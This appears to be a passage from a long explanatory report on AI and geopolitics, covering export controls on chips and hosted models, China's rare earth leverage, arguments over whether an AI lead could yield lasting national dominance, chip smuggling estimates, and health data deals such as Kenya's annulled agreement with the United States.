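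Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49%, lost access to its Microsoft email and other services in July 2025, a few days after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the cut-off, and Microsoft soon restored the service. Here an American company seems to have applied European sanctions to an Indian customer. If so, legal authority over a hub can belong to any government whose market the company needs, as well as to the company's home government. Neither case involved AI directly, but many businesses get their AI tools through the same providers and accounts.

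Governments saw a more direct demonstration in June 2026, when the United States restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Anthropic told to shut down flagship AI models for foreign users* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the order of 12 June denied the models to all foreigners, wherever they were, including Anthropic employees who were not American citizens. To comply, Anthropic had to disable the models for all its customers. *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the order as an export control directive, so Washington had applied the same type of law to models as to chips.

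*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off. On 27 June, The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions would get Mythos 5 back. The list was limited to American organisations, so a large group of private American companies were due to regain access before even allied governments.

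The government gave the order because it feared Mythos would help cyberattackers, and there is no sign that it wanted anything from Europe in return. Anthropic has since released a newer Fable model to the public. The episode is therefore weak evidence of coercion, but it is good evidence that the government has the means to coerce. Its order to a single company took effect the same day, and it didn't have to seize or track any hardware. The order especially hurt people defending foreign computer networks, because a model that finds unknown security flaws is as useful for repairing them as for exploiting them.

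The November rule repealed the special export category that the Diffusion Rule had created for models' trained parameters. The repeal may be less reassuring to foreign customers than it appears, because the government acted in June by issuing an order to one developer.

### Rare earths and gallium

China has a choke point of its own at the other end of the supply chain, in the refining of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of this refining at more than 90%. In April 2025 China began requiring a licence for each export of seven of the metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into strong magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In October 2025 it announced controls on five more, and on some processing technology and battery materials. It also claimed authority for the first time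 over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips.

China suspended the October controls for a year, until November 2026, after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, while the two governments negotiated over a lasting trade deal (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The suspension never covered the April licences, which still apply.

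China similarly restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which matter more directly for chips, and then eased the restrictions. A 2024 notice generally prohibited their export to the United States. China suspended that clause in November 2025, and *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that the suspension now runs until 27 January 2027. Sales to American military users remain banned.

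Of all the levers, China's rare earth controls have come closest to producing an exchange of concessions, since China suspended them as part of a wider deal that also covered tariffs. The deal alone does not show how much the United States gave up because of rare earths in particular. Extending the suspension only briefly keeps the threat in place during the talks without reducing China's exports. It may also discourage competitors, because a new refinery takes years to build and could lose money if Chinese supplies return in full before it opens.

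Most countries that mine such materials can't use them as leverage the way China does. According to *AI's Political Impact*, mining alone rarely gives a country bargaining power if it has to send the ore elsewhere for processing. China can also use its leverage against the United States, which limits what American control of chips can achieve. American officials considering a new chip rule have to allow for Chinese retaliation that could stop American factories.

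### Influence without a threat

A government that depends heavily on another may adjust its choices before anyone asks it to, as *AI's Political Impact* suggests happened with the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms. The dependence need not involve AI. A country that sells most of its goods to one power, or relies on that power's army, has a reason to buy its data centres from that power even if a competitor charges less.

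Some regions seem to have more room for choice than others. Developing countries in Latin America send a disproportionate share of their exports to the United States, whereas those in East Asia and the Pacific sell about equally to the United States and China. East Asian governments therefore have reasons to avoid offending either power and may put more effort into hedging between them. The World Bank also sees the influence of dependence in the American-led Pax Silica declaration on technology supply chains, whose signatories tend to rely on the United States for trade and defence more than it relies on them.

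Both powers add rewards to this background pressure. An American programme launched in July 2025 promotes exports to allies of complete AI systems, from hardware to services. China's Digital Silk Road, which began in 2015, helps developing countries build 5G networks, undersea cables and data centres. Each new customer lowers the supplier's average costs and makes its technical rules more likely to become the global standard. The customer may be getting a good deal, but once its developers and public services are built around one supplier's products, leaving becomes more expensive and *s* in the sum above gets smaller.

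Comparing close partners with distant ones, as in the Cartagena case, can't show whether a country gave in to its patron or agreed with it. A better test would follow the same country as its dependence changed while its government and interests stayed much the same. If the country gained a new export market in China and then became more willing to buy Chinese cloud services, dependence would be a more likely cause than agreement.

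The response of banks in Singapore is easier to interpret. The American rule applies to those who ship, own and operate the chips, not to lenders. The banks seem to have concluded on their own that a data centre with Chinese tenants might soon be unable to get chips, so they held back credit. They did this a few days after the rule appeared, and it is hard to see what else would explain the change. A rule can therefore influence many more decisions than the licensing office reviews.

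### What the levers cost their users

Companies bear the first cost. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Holds Server Orders in Four Southeast Asian Markets* (2026) reports that Nvidia recorded $104 billion in revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72% more than the year before. The sales at risk are smaller, since a company can bill a customer in Singapore for servers that go to another country, but still large enough to give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby for looser rules. Foreign governments know this, and the repeated reversals between 2025 and 2026 also give them reason to think the next rule may not last, which lowers *p*, the probability they attach to an American threat.

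Whether controls push buyers towards substitutes depends on the layer. Three years after the first controls, American companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, which suggests that they still expected great demand there and that Chinese chips had not replaced American ones. Models are much easier to replace. A government that loses access to an American model can download an open-weight one, though the best of these are some months behind the frontier. Refined minerals are in between, because other countries have the ores but would need years to build the refineries.

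Evasion of US chip controls weakens the effort to keep chips from China more than it weakens US leverage over third countries. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They also point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. When Washington closes one route, the trade tends to move to another, so the next rule has to cover more countries and more innocent customers. The rules began with sales to China and now extend to a Brazilian company with no Chinese business.

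Such measures also reduce allies' trust in the United States. The latest dispute concerns the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress that would make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan tighten controls on selling chipmaking equipment to China or face American restrictions. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that the bill goes "way too far" and warned that it would hurt ASML, according to a Reuters report summarised by seldon.report. American controls on chipmaking work much better with Dutch cooperation, because no American company makes the most advanced lithography machines. If Washington obtains that cooperation by threats, the Dutch government and ASML will have a reason to reduce the machines' American content, which gives Washington the legal basis for its threats.

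## Could one country turn an AI lead into lasting dominance?

The leverage that governments now get from chips, minerals and hosted models could fade as other countries find substitutes. To dominate for good, a country would need a lead that the others can't close. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Military force is the obvious way to get one, but in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, asks whether a country could get one through economic growth alone. He argues that the leader in AI might eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls the argument speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively.

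### Why growth might speed up

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. Two countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and after a century of equal growth it would still be about eight times as large.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all the work people can do, which for Davidson includes physical work. At present a country can use its output to build more machines but not more people, and beyond some point extra machines are of little use without people to work with them. AGI and capable robots could speed up growth by letting a country turn output into more labour, which would then produce more output.

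*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why industrial growth driven by AI and robots could be faster than exponential. If a country doubles the industry that makes its AI and robots, it also doubles what that industry can make. If the extra AI workers also improve efficiency at all, output more than doubles, so the next doubling takes less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could eventually double every few years or even months, until natural resources run short.

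Research adds a second feedback. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation in which technology improves at a rate proportional to *S*^0.75 / *A*^2.4, where *S* is the number of researchers and *A* is the level of technology. The first exponent is below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and the second reflects discoveries getting harder as technology advances. With these numbers, 4% more researchers each year gives long-run technological growth of 1.25% a year (0.75 ÷ 2.4 × 4%). Sustaining ten times that growth rate for a decade would take an immediate 21.5-fold increase in research effort and then 40% growth every year, reaching about 620 times the original effort. Humanity can't train that many scientists, but AI could do the equivalent work if it can replace them and there are enough chips to run it.

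Davidson illustrates the result with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Under this equation, a country's growth rate is *k* times its output, so it grows faster as it gets bigger. For example, two countries could start with outputs of 2 and 1, with *t* measured in years and *k* set at 0.01.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's yearly growth rate | Ratio of outputs |
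|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 4% | 3 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 20% | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 100% | 51 |

Under equal exponential growth, the ratio would have stayed at 2. In year 50 the equation makes the leader's output infinite, so it can describe a real economy only until some physical limit slows growth. The two countries follow the same path, with the follower always 50 years behind. This constant delay becomes an enormous gap in output because the leader is growing so fast.

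### Trade, copying and other objections

The leader in this example starts with two-thirds of the combined output, but no country has close to that share of world output, and the United States has about a quarter. Countries that trade heavily with each other also grow more like one economy than like separate ones, so if all the countries outside the United States traded together, they would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson accepts this objection and concludes that the leader, or the bloc it leads, needs more than half of world output.

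Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of the world's output, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American share is already 25%, so it can't rise eightfold, but American output could rise eightfold relative to everyone else's. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would then go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73% of the total, close to Davidson's own figure of about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

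However, no country can make everything it needs to keep growing. The United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson replies that a break in trade would hurt everyone. If every country's output fell by two-thirds, a leader with 60% of world output would still have 60%. If its output then doubled every year, it would regain its earlier output in about 19 months. A leader that can credibly threaten such a break might never need to carry it out. It could negotiate terms of trade that let it outgrow the others, or withdraw from trade gradually so that its output never fell.

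This reply depends on the damage being roughly equal. If the other countries had the lithography machines and refined minerals, the leader's output might fall to a third while theirs fell only to a half. A lead of 60 to 40 would then become 20 to 20, and the leader would lose its majority. China's rare earth controls have shown that a country with a smaller AI industry can seriously harm one with a larger industry.

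Davidson takes technological diffusion, the spread of a technology beyond its developers, more seriously than any other objection. Followers can copy technology that a leader had to discover, which helps explain why Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States. This has already happened with AI. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph relating the model's performance to the computing it did before answering, and that graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of a model that a company sells access to, and anyone who obtains a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

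The leading country's own companies would do much to spread the gains from AI abroad. AI supplies cognitive work, which is most valuable when combined with factories, materials and manual workers, and most of those are outside the United States. Davidson imagines an American AI instructing workers in a German factory on how to build better robots. Several American companies would compete for that German customer, and each generation of robots would then build the next one in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban many profitable sales, accepting a lower national income in exchange for a larger share of world income. Many Americans would also object to making fellow democracies poorer.

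Davidson sees two ways such an effort might happen anyway. A small group could stage a coup in the United States and use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. Or the United States and its allies could shut out authoritarian countries for ideological or security reasons, extending current export controls on AI chips. A Chinese-led bloc could do the same if China took the lead.

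The last objection is that a bloc which outgrew the rest of the world would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Suppose 100 people had equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a trading bloc and leave the other 49 behind, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join. Davidson answers that members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make promises they can't break. He is more persuaded that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government can stop part of its economy from breaking away. The reply about ideology looks weaker now than when he wrote, because the MATCH Act would put pressure on two democratic allies, the Netherlands and Japan.

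Davidson concludes that, after AGI, a country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted short-term losses, acted as a unit and tried hard to stop others from copying it. He doesn't know whether the spread of technology to other countries would keep an American-led bloc below 90% of world output.

Even a 90% share of world output might not last, because the leader would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and the followers would catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If the solar system were divided according to each country's share of world output, the leader's temporary 90% would become permanent. Its share would rise further if the first to arrive could take everything.

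Davidson also considers whether a single company could become dominant. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled its capital every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson first thought this unlikely because he expected physical capital to take about a year to double soon after AGI. He later called it more plausible if AI had first improved itself rapidly. A company would coordinate its activities better than a country would, but its government would have strong reasons to intervene.

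### Would a few months' lead be enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, thinks a lead of months could be enough to give even a small country lasting dominance. He assumes AI takes over research in the leading country first and speeds up its progress about a hundredfold. People elsewhere would still need months to buy a new product, take it apart and work out how to make it. Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks, because hardly any humans would know the important secrets and spies could not join research teams made up of AIs.

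If progress is 100 times faster, a six-month lead is equivalent to 50 years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo, citing Israel as an example, says that over the past century a lead of 20 years in military technology, or at most 40, has arguably been decisive. He assumes that nobody attacks the leader or imposes a tight embargo while it is still building its robot industry.

Davidson answers that the followers would have AI too. If AI makes inventing a hundred times faster, he sees no reason it wouldn't speed up copying as much, since copying starts with more clues. He expects most technology to spread through sales and publications, with spies and hackers playing a small part. Companies such as ASML could also demand a large share of the profits, or wait and work with the country in second place. Kokotajlo replies that at that pace, an AI six months old would be hopelessly behind, and that a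 leader could bribe, hack or buy its way around an uncooperative supplier.

Davidson concedes that followers might well be too slow to keep up while AI is improving fastest. He expects them to get equally good AI once that burst ends, and then to catch up in industry if building robots and factories takes many more years. Kokotajlo expects the industrial buildout to overlap with the rapid AI progress, so the leader would already own most of the important machinery by the time followers had equally good AI. They now disagree mainly about how fast factories can build more factories, and no economy has yet had robots do this without people.

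### Economists who expect no such acceleration

Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much, as Davidson acknowledges. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, collects estimates of how much AI will raise output. Daron Acemoglu's is the lowest, at 0.9 to 1.6% for the United States over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects 7% worldwide over the same period, and Aldasoro and colleagues estimate 20 to 45% for the United States. These are one-off gains in the level of output, spread over a decade.

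These estimates all assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. The economist Robin Hanson modelled machines that could do every human task and got growth of 45% a year. At that rate, an economy would take about 16 days to pass the top of Acemoglu's ten-year estimate. The low estimates are therefore not evidence about what full automation would do, and the White House economists leave AGI outside the scope of their paper.

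There is also an argument that growth could stay slow even with very capable AI. As machines make some goods cheap, people spend more of their income on whatever machines can't produce, and growth comes to depend on those things. Agriculture employed 43% of American workers in 1860 and 1.2% in 2015, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. Farms became far more productive over that time, which left a small farm sector and many people doing other work. If regulation or a preference for human company kept people doing even a modest part of the economy's work, GDP growth might never become explosive.

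Services that still take as long as ever, such as haircuts and court hearings, limit GDP more than they limit power. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that physical output could grow enormously without GDP keeping pace. A country that could double its stock of robots, chips and weapons every few months would alarm its neighbours even if its measured GDP growth was modest. Davidson's argument needs machines to do nearly all the work of making more machines, but people could still do other work.

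### What the Industrial Revolution suggests

The White House economists named their paper after the Great Divergence, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world after centuries of similarly slow growth. They ask whether AI will cause a second one but don't answer the question, and mostly compare current investment, performance and use. On most of these measures they rank the United States first, China second and the European Union third. Their paper also sets out government policy, and ends by reviewing what President Trump is doing to keep America in the lead.

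In the first divergence, income per person in Britain went from about five times Mali's in 1800 to about 25 times today. The 1800 figure is a rough estimate, because Mali has no direct estimates from before 1950 and historians use figures for West Africa instead. New technology did eventually reach Mali, but the gap is still much wider than it was in 1800.

The United States and Germany copied Britain's methods and overtook it. Both already had skilled workers, capital and governments able to support new industries. More recently, many developing countries have grown faster than rich ones. The Industrial Revolution is therefore a poor precedent for one country's lasting dominance, although it does show that other countries can stay poor for a long time.

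Early AI use fits this pattern. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's generative AI use in 2024, a high share for the size of their economies. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1%, partly because of a lack of electricity. If AI widens the gap between countries again, China may keep up with the United States while Mali falls further behind both.

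A delay also leaves a wider income gap when the leader grows quickly. If a country reaches each level of income ten years after the leader, its income is about 18% lower than the leader's when the leader grows at 2% a year. At 20% growth, its income is less than a sixth of the leader's.

### How quickly AI spreads today

Current evidence can test part of the diffusion objection. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single index of capability. By this measure, American developers have made every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. According to Business Today (2026), however, Stanford University's AI Index describes the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026.

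The findings conflict less than they appear to, because a small gap in scores can represent months of progress. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's index. That is only about 5% of a frontier model's score, but it corresponds to a delay of four months. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Eight points would take seven months at that rate, so the frontier must have risen faster than its trend in early 2026, or in jumps.

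The two indices disagree about whether China has ever matched the United States. Stanford counts DeepSeek-R1 as briefly matching the best American model in February 2025, while Epoch AI's index shows no Chinese model at the frontier. Neither index covers the models of autumn 2026 or anything developers have not made public.

Few other countries are close to the AI frontier. The Council of Economic Advisers cites a Microsoft report from November 2025 in which only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200. Israel, last of the seven, was 11 months behind. Countries without such a model can still use recent open-weight ones, such as Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

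The ability to make chips has spread much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million, and that the average Huawei chip will be about one-seventh as powerful. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei's share would be less than 4% of Nvidia's total, or at most 6% given the range of the estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and still put the computing power it produces at 4% of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027.

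Huawei's immediate problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. As Chinese memory production grows, the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more. They are weaker because export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China. Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips into one system, with 384 in a 2025 design compared with 72 in Nvidia's. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

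Smuggling gives China another source of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into the country through the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute. It uses two methods. The first starts with nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and journalists described as diverted or missing, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. This gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each one probably sold, which gives about 700,000.

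The combined estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would come from smuggled chips. The total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Trade records also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggling attempts continued in 2026. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found advanced AI chips in 72 servers that the sender had declared as computer parts.

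These quantities are large for China, equal to about three-quarters of the AI computing power Huawei will produce in 2026. They matter much less for the balance between the two countries, because Nvidia makes 660,000 H100-equivalents in about ten days. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of America's compute, which suggests that ideas for building models cross borders far more easily than the machines that run them.

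### If AI did the research itself

A seven-month lag matters more when the leader is growing faster. Suppose the lag applied to a country's whole output. If output doubled every 30 years, the leader would be 1.4% ahead. If it doubled every year, the leader would be 50% ahead, and if it doubled every month, the leader would be ahead by a factor of 128. But a lag measured while people do the research may change when AI does it. If AI also made copying a hundred times faster, seven months would shrink to about two days.

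Chinese developers have kept up partly by reading what American companies publish and using what they sell, so the evidence on models would be the least reliable guide to a world where AI did the research inside a few data centres. The leader could then publish less and keep its best systems for its own use. A company could decide alone to publish less, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it can cut foreigners off from a hosted model within a day. Open-weight releases would help other countries only while some developer near the frontier still wanted to publish them. A Chinese company might stop once its models were doing valuable research, or its government might make it stop.

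The gap in chips would matter more once AIs do research. Human researchers need compute only to test their ideas, but AI researchers also need it to run, so a country with more chips would have more researchers. On the counts discussed earlier, the United States has between 5 and 13 times as much AI compute as China. If the two countries had equally good models and technology, and research effort were proportional to compute, MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation implies that the United States would make discoveries between three and seven times as fast (5^0.75 and 13^0.75). This estimate leaves out copying, which would narrow the difference, and the need for laboratories and experiments, which probably would too.

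Smuggling would still depend on people, lorries and customs forms, so it could hardly get faster as research sped up. If AI redesigned chips several times during a three-month shipment, the smuggled chips would be several generations old when they arrived. Smuggled chips already in use would remain useful, because a better model can do more on the same chip.

The strongest part of the diffusion objection is that factories and mines would remain where they are, at least at first. This gives other countries something to bargain with, because the leader would need German machine tools or Chinese rare earths until it could replace them. How long that took would determine whether a burst of research turned into lasting economic dominance.

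### The military route

Davidson deliberately leaves out war, though a government that expected to fall hopelessly behind might go to war to prevent it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Powerful AI might provide it through new weapons, devastating cyberattacks or very effective influence operations. They consider these capabilities speculative and doubt that such an advantage is possible.

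Nuclear retaliation is the main obstacle to lasting dominance. A country that wanted to dominate a nuclear power would have to reduce the expected damage from a counter-attack to a level it could accept. Suppose the rival had 300 warheads and the attacker had a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. On average three would get through, and the chance of stopping all of them would be about 5%. The attacker would also have to trust a system that it could never fully test against a real enemy.

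Rivals might act on the fear of such an advantage even if it is impossible. If they believed the United States would soon be able to end their independence, some might attack its AI programme first, despite the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest call this preventive conflict, and the researchers they cite differ widely on how likely it is. Keeping AI development in private hands may not reassure rivals. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

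The United States could promise not to use a decisive advantage to threaten other countries' survival, but it would struggle to make the promise believable. A government that breaks its word normally damages its reputation, but that damage might seem trivial next to control of the world, so even a government that intended to break the promise would be willing to make it. A sincere president could have a successor who felt differently, and having that much power might change what a government wanted.

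Patell and Guest think a promise of restraint by the United States becomes more practical when rivals are uncertain. A rival government needs less reassurance to decide against war if it doubts that the United States would want to destroy it, or that an AI lead could bring lasting dominance. If it also expects to catch up within a few years, the promise only has to hold until then.

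## How is data taken from poorer countries, and who gains from it?

A country with most of the world's chips can still need data from countries with very few. In December 2025 Kenya agreed to give the United States access to data from its health system in a deal that brought $1.6 billion in aid. Kenya's High Court struck the deal down a year later. In 2023 hundreds of thousands of Kenyans let a private company scan their irises for about $50 each in cryptocurrency. The two cases differed in who bought the data, how consent was given and how the data was used, though critics call both data extraction.

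| Kind of data | Who usually collects it | On what consent | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text and images | Model developers, using programs that copy web pages | Usually none beyond the decision to publish | General knowledge and command of languages |
| Traces of product use | Online platforms and AI companies | Terms of service | Better products, targeted advertising, training examples |
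| Biometric data | Governments, their contractors, identity companies | Anything from a signed form to none | Recognition systems that work on more people |
| Health and genetic records | Clinics, ministries, researchers | Consent to treatment, less often to reuse | Outbreak forecasts, new drugs and diagnostic tools |
| Recordings of less-used languages | Broadcasters, volunteers, contractors | Anything from none to a community's agreement | Speech recognition and translation |

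Poor countries supply little of the public text used to train AI models. More than 40% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers have used for training, are in English. Swahili, which perhaps 100 million people speak, accounts for well under 0.1%. These figures understate what countries such as Nigeria and India contribute, because their people write some of the English text. Still, no frontier model depends on text from any one poor country. Speakers of less-used languages more often complain that models work badly in their languages than that their text was taken.

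Online services record their users' searches, clicks, locations and conversations. *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development* (Salami, 2024) gives the example of Free Basics, through which Facebook offered people in poor countries free access to part of the internet and collected data about what they did there. Advertisers pay much less to reach such users. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada, and about $4.50 per user in the region that includes Africa and Latin America.

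Salami also describes Africa as a testing ground, saying that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried out its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election before using them in America and Britain. But the Kenyan election came after the American election and British referendum that made the company notorious, both held in 2016.

The law gives people in poor countries less protection. According to *AI's Political Impact*, 73% of developing countries had data protection laws in 2026, compared with 98% of advanced economies, and developing countries rarely enforce the laws they have. Salami found that 36 of Africa's 54 countries had such a law in 2023, but only 26 had an authority to apply it. Companies also train models on data collected for other purposes and keep poor records of where it came from, so people who would have objected may never find out.

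### Why individual consent protects so little

Even a well-enforced consent law protects people only as individuals, but data about one person often reveals facts about others. Economists call this an externality, an effect on people outside a transaction. According to the World Bank's chapter, one user's data adds little to a company's predictions about that user but helps it predict what similar people will do.

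Suppose a lender wants to know about the finances of three market traders, Amina, Beatrice and Carol. Full knowledge of one trader's finances is worth $10 to the lender, and each trader values her privacy at $12. If the traders had nothing in common, none of them would sell, because the lender would pay at most $10 and each trader would want at least $12. But they run similar stalls in the same market, so the lender can use one trader's records to work out 60% of what it wants to know about each of the others. With two traders' records, it can work out 80% about the third.

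Amina sells first, for $12. The lender gains $10 from what it learns about her and $6 from what it can infer about each of the other two, or $22 in all. Beatrice has now lost 60% of her privacy without agreeing to anything, so she will accept $4.80 for the remaining 40%. Her records are worth $6 to the lender, $4 for the rest of her own finances and $2 for a better guess about Carol's, so she sells too. Carol wants $2.40 for the last 20% of her privacy, but the lender will pay at most $2, so she keeps her records.

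| Trader | Privacy lost | Payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | $12.00 | $12.00 | $0 |
| Beatrice | $12.00 | $4.80 | −$7.20 |
| Carol | $9.60 | $0 | −$9.60 |

The lender has paid $16.80 for information worth $28 to it, a gain of $11.20. The traders have lost $16.80 between them, so the four parties together are $5.60 worse off than if nobody had sold. Carol, the only trader who refused, has lost the most. Every sale was voluntary, so a law requiring consent would have changed nothing. The traders could have protected themselves only by refusing together, which is why *AI's Political Impact* favours collective arrangements over giving each person property rights in their own data.

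Such spillovers can also be good. One patient's records may help doctors treat others, in which case people may share too little. Their size depends on the type of data. A person's genome reveals a lot about a sister who never gave a sample, while an iris scan reveals almost nothing about anyone else.

Countries can be in Beatrice's position too, because once one country has shared samples of a virus that crosses borders, its neighbours have less to bargain with. Tracking an outbreak is different, because each country's data makes the others' data more useful. Stephanie Psaki, who coordinated global health security under President Biden, told the American investigative news organisation ProPublica that fighting Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo requires data and samples from all nine of its neighbours.

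### Health data in exchange for aid

The Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development in 2025 and began to offer health aid through agreements with individual governments. Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements* counted 36 signatories by 19 November 2026. The administration also asks these governments for separate agreements on data and on biological specimens.

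Bass published the American template for the data agreements in *US Demands Log-In Credentials for Other Countries' Health Data Systems*. The template would give the United States logins to up to seven kinds of system, including electronic medical records, for 25 years, although the aid lasts at most five. American law alone would govern the agreement, and a country that withdrew would have to keep the access open for another ten years. The U.S. Government's companion *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) covers samples and genetic sequences from new diseases that could cause epidemics.

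Recipient governments negotiated some of these terms down. *“America First” Global Health Agreements*, by the American advocacy group Public Citizen, compares nine signed agreements with the template. It found that most of the countries whose data terms are known had cut the template's 25-year data term to five, seven or ten years. Most of the nine agreements kept a clause that lets the United States end the aid if the other government fails to share data or specimens as agreed.

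#### Kenya's agreement and the court

Kenya was the first country to sign. Under its *Cooperation Framework* (2025) with the United States, the United States would spend $175 million on data systems. The plans include AI to detect outbreaks and forecast demand for medicines, and machine learning to help clinicians make decisions. Kenya would pay any running costs for software and cloud services that the United States didn't cover. The framework also lists "embedding American standards for data governance" among its aims, so the money would help make Kenya a long-term customer for American technology as well as a source of data.

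Kenya's data agreement was much milder than the template. According to *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula, 2026), Kenya was to supply totals and other system-level data, and to withhold records of identifiable people "to the maximum extent practical". Kenya kept sole ownership of the data, Kenyan law prevailed in any disagreement, and the United States could use the data only for the framework's purposes. Maleche and colleagues object that Kenya had no clear way to check what happened to the data after it left, so its ownership might mean little. They also fear that people with HIV or tuberculosis will avoid clinics if they think their records could reach the police or immigration officials.

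According to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*, Kenya refused to sign a specimen-sharing agreement with the United States but offered to share data on request if its regulators approved and the data came from US-supported work.

Senator Okiya Omtatah and a consumer group challenged the deal in court. A judge suspended its data provisions within days, and in May 2026 the Court of Appeal let the deal go ahead until a final ruling. On 8 December 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi annulled both the framework and the data agreement. She refused the government's request for a 30-day delay, and the government said it would appeal, according to Associated Press' *Court nullifies US$2.5b ‘America First’ health deal* (2026). The legal group KELIN, where Maleche and Wafula work, reports in *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya – USA Health Cooperation Framework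 … Unconstitutional* (2026) that the judge ruled this way because the executive had bound Kenyans to the agreements without meaningful public participation. If that was the main fault, a later government might be able to sign similar terms after a proper public debate.

#### Other governments

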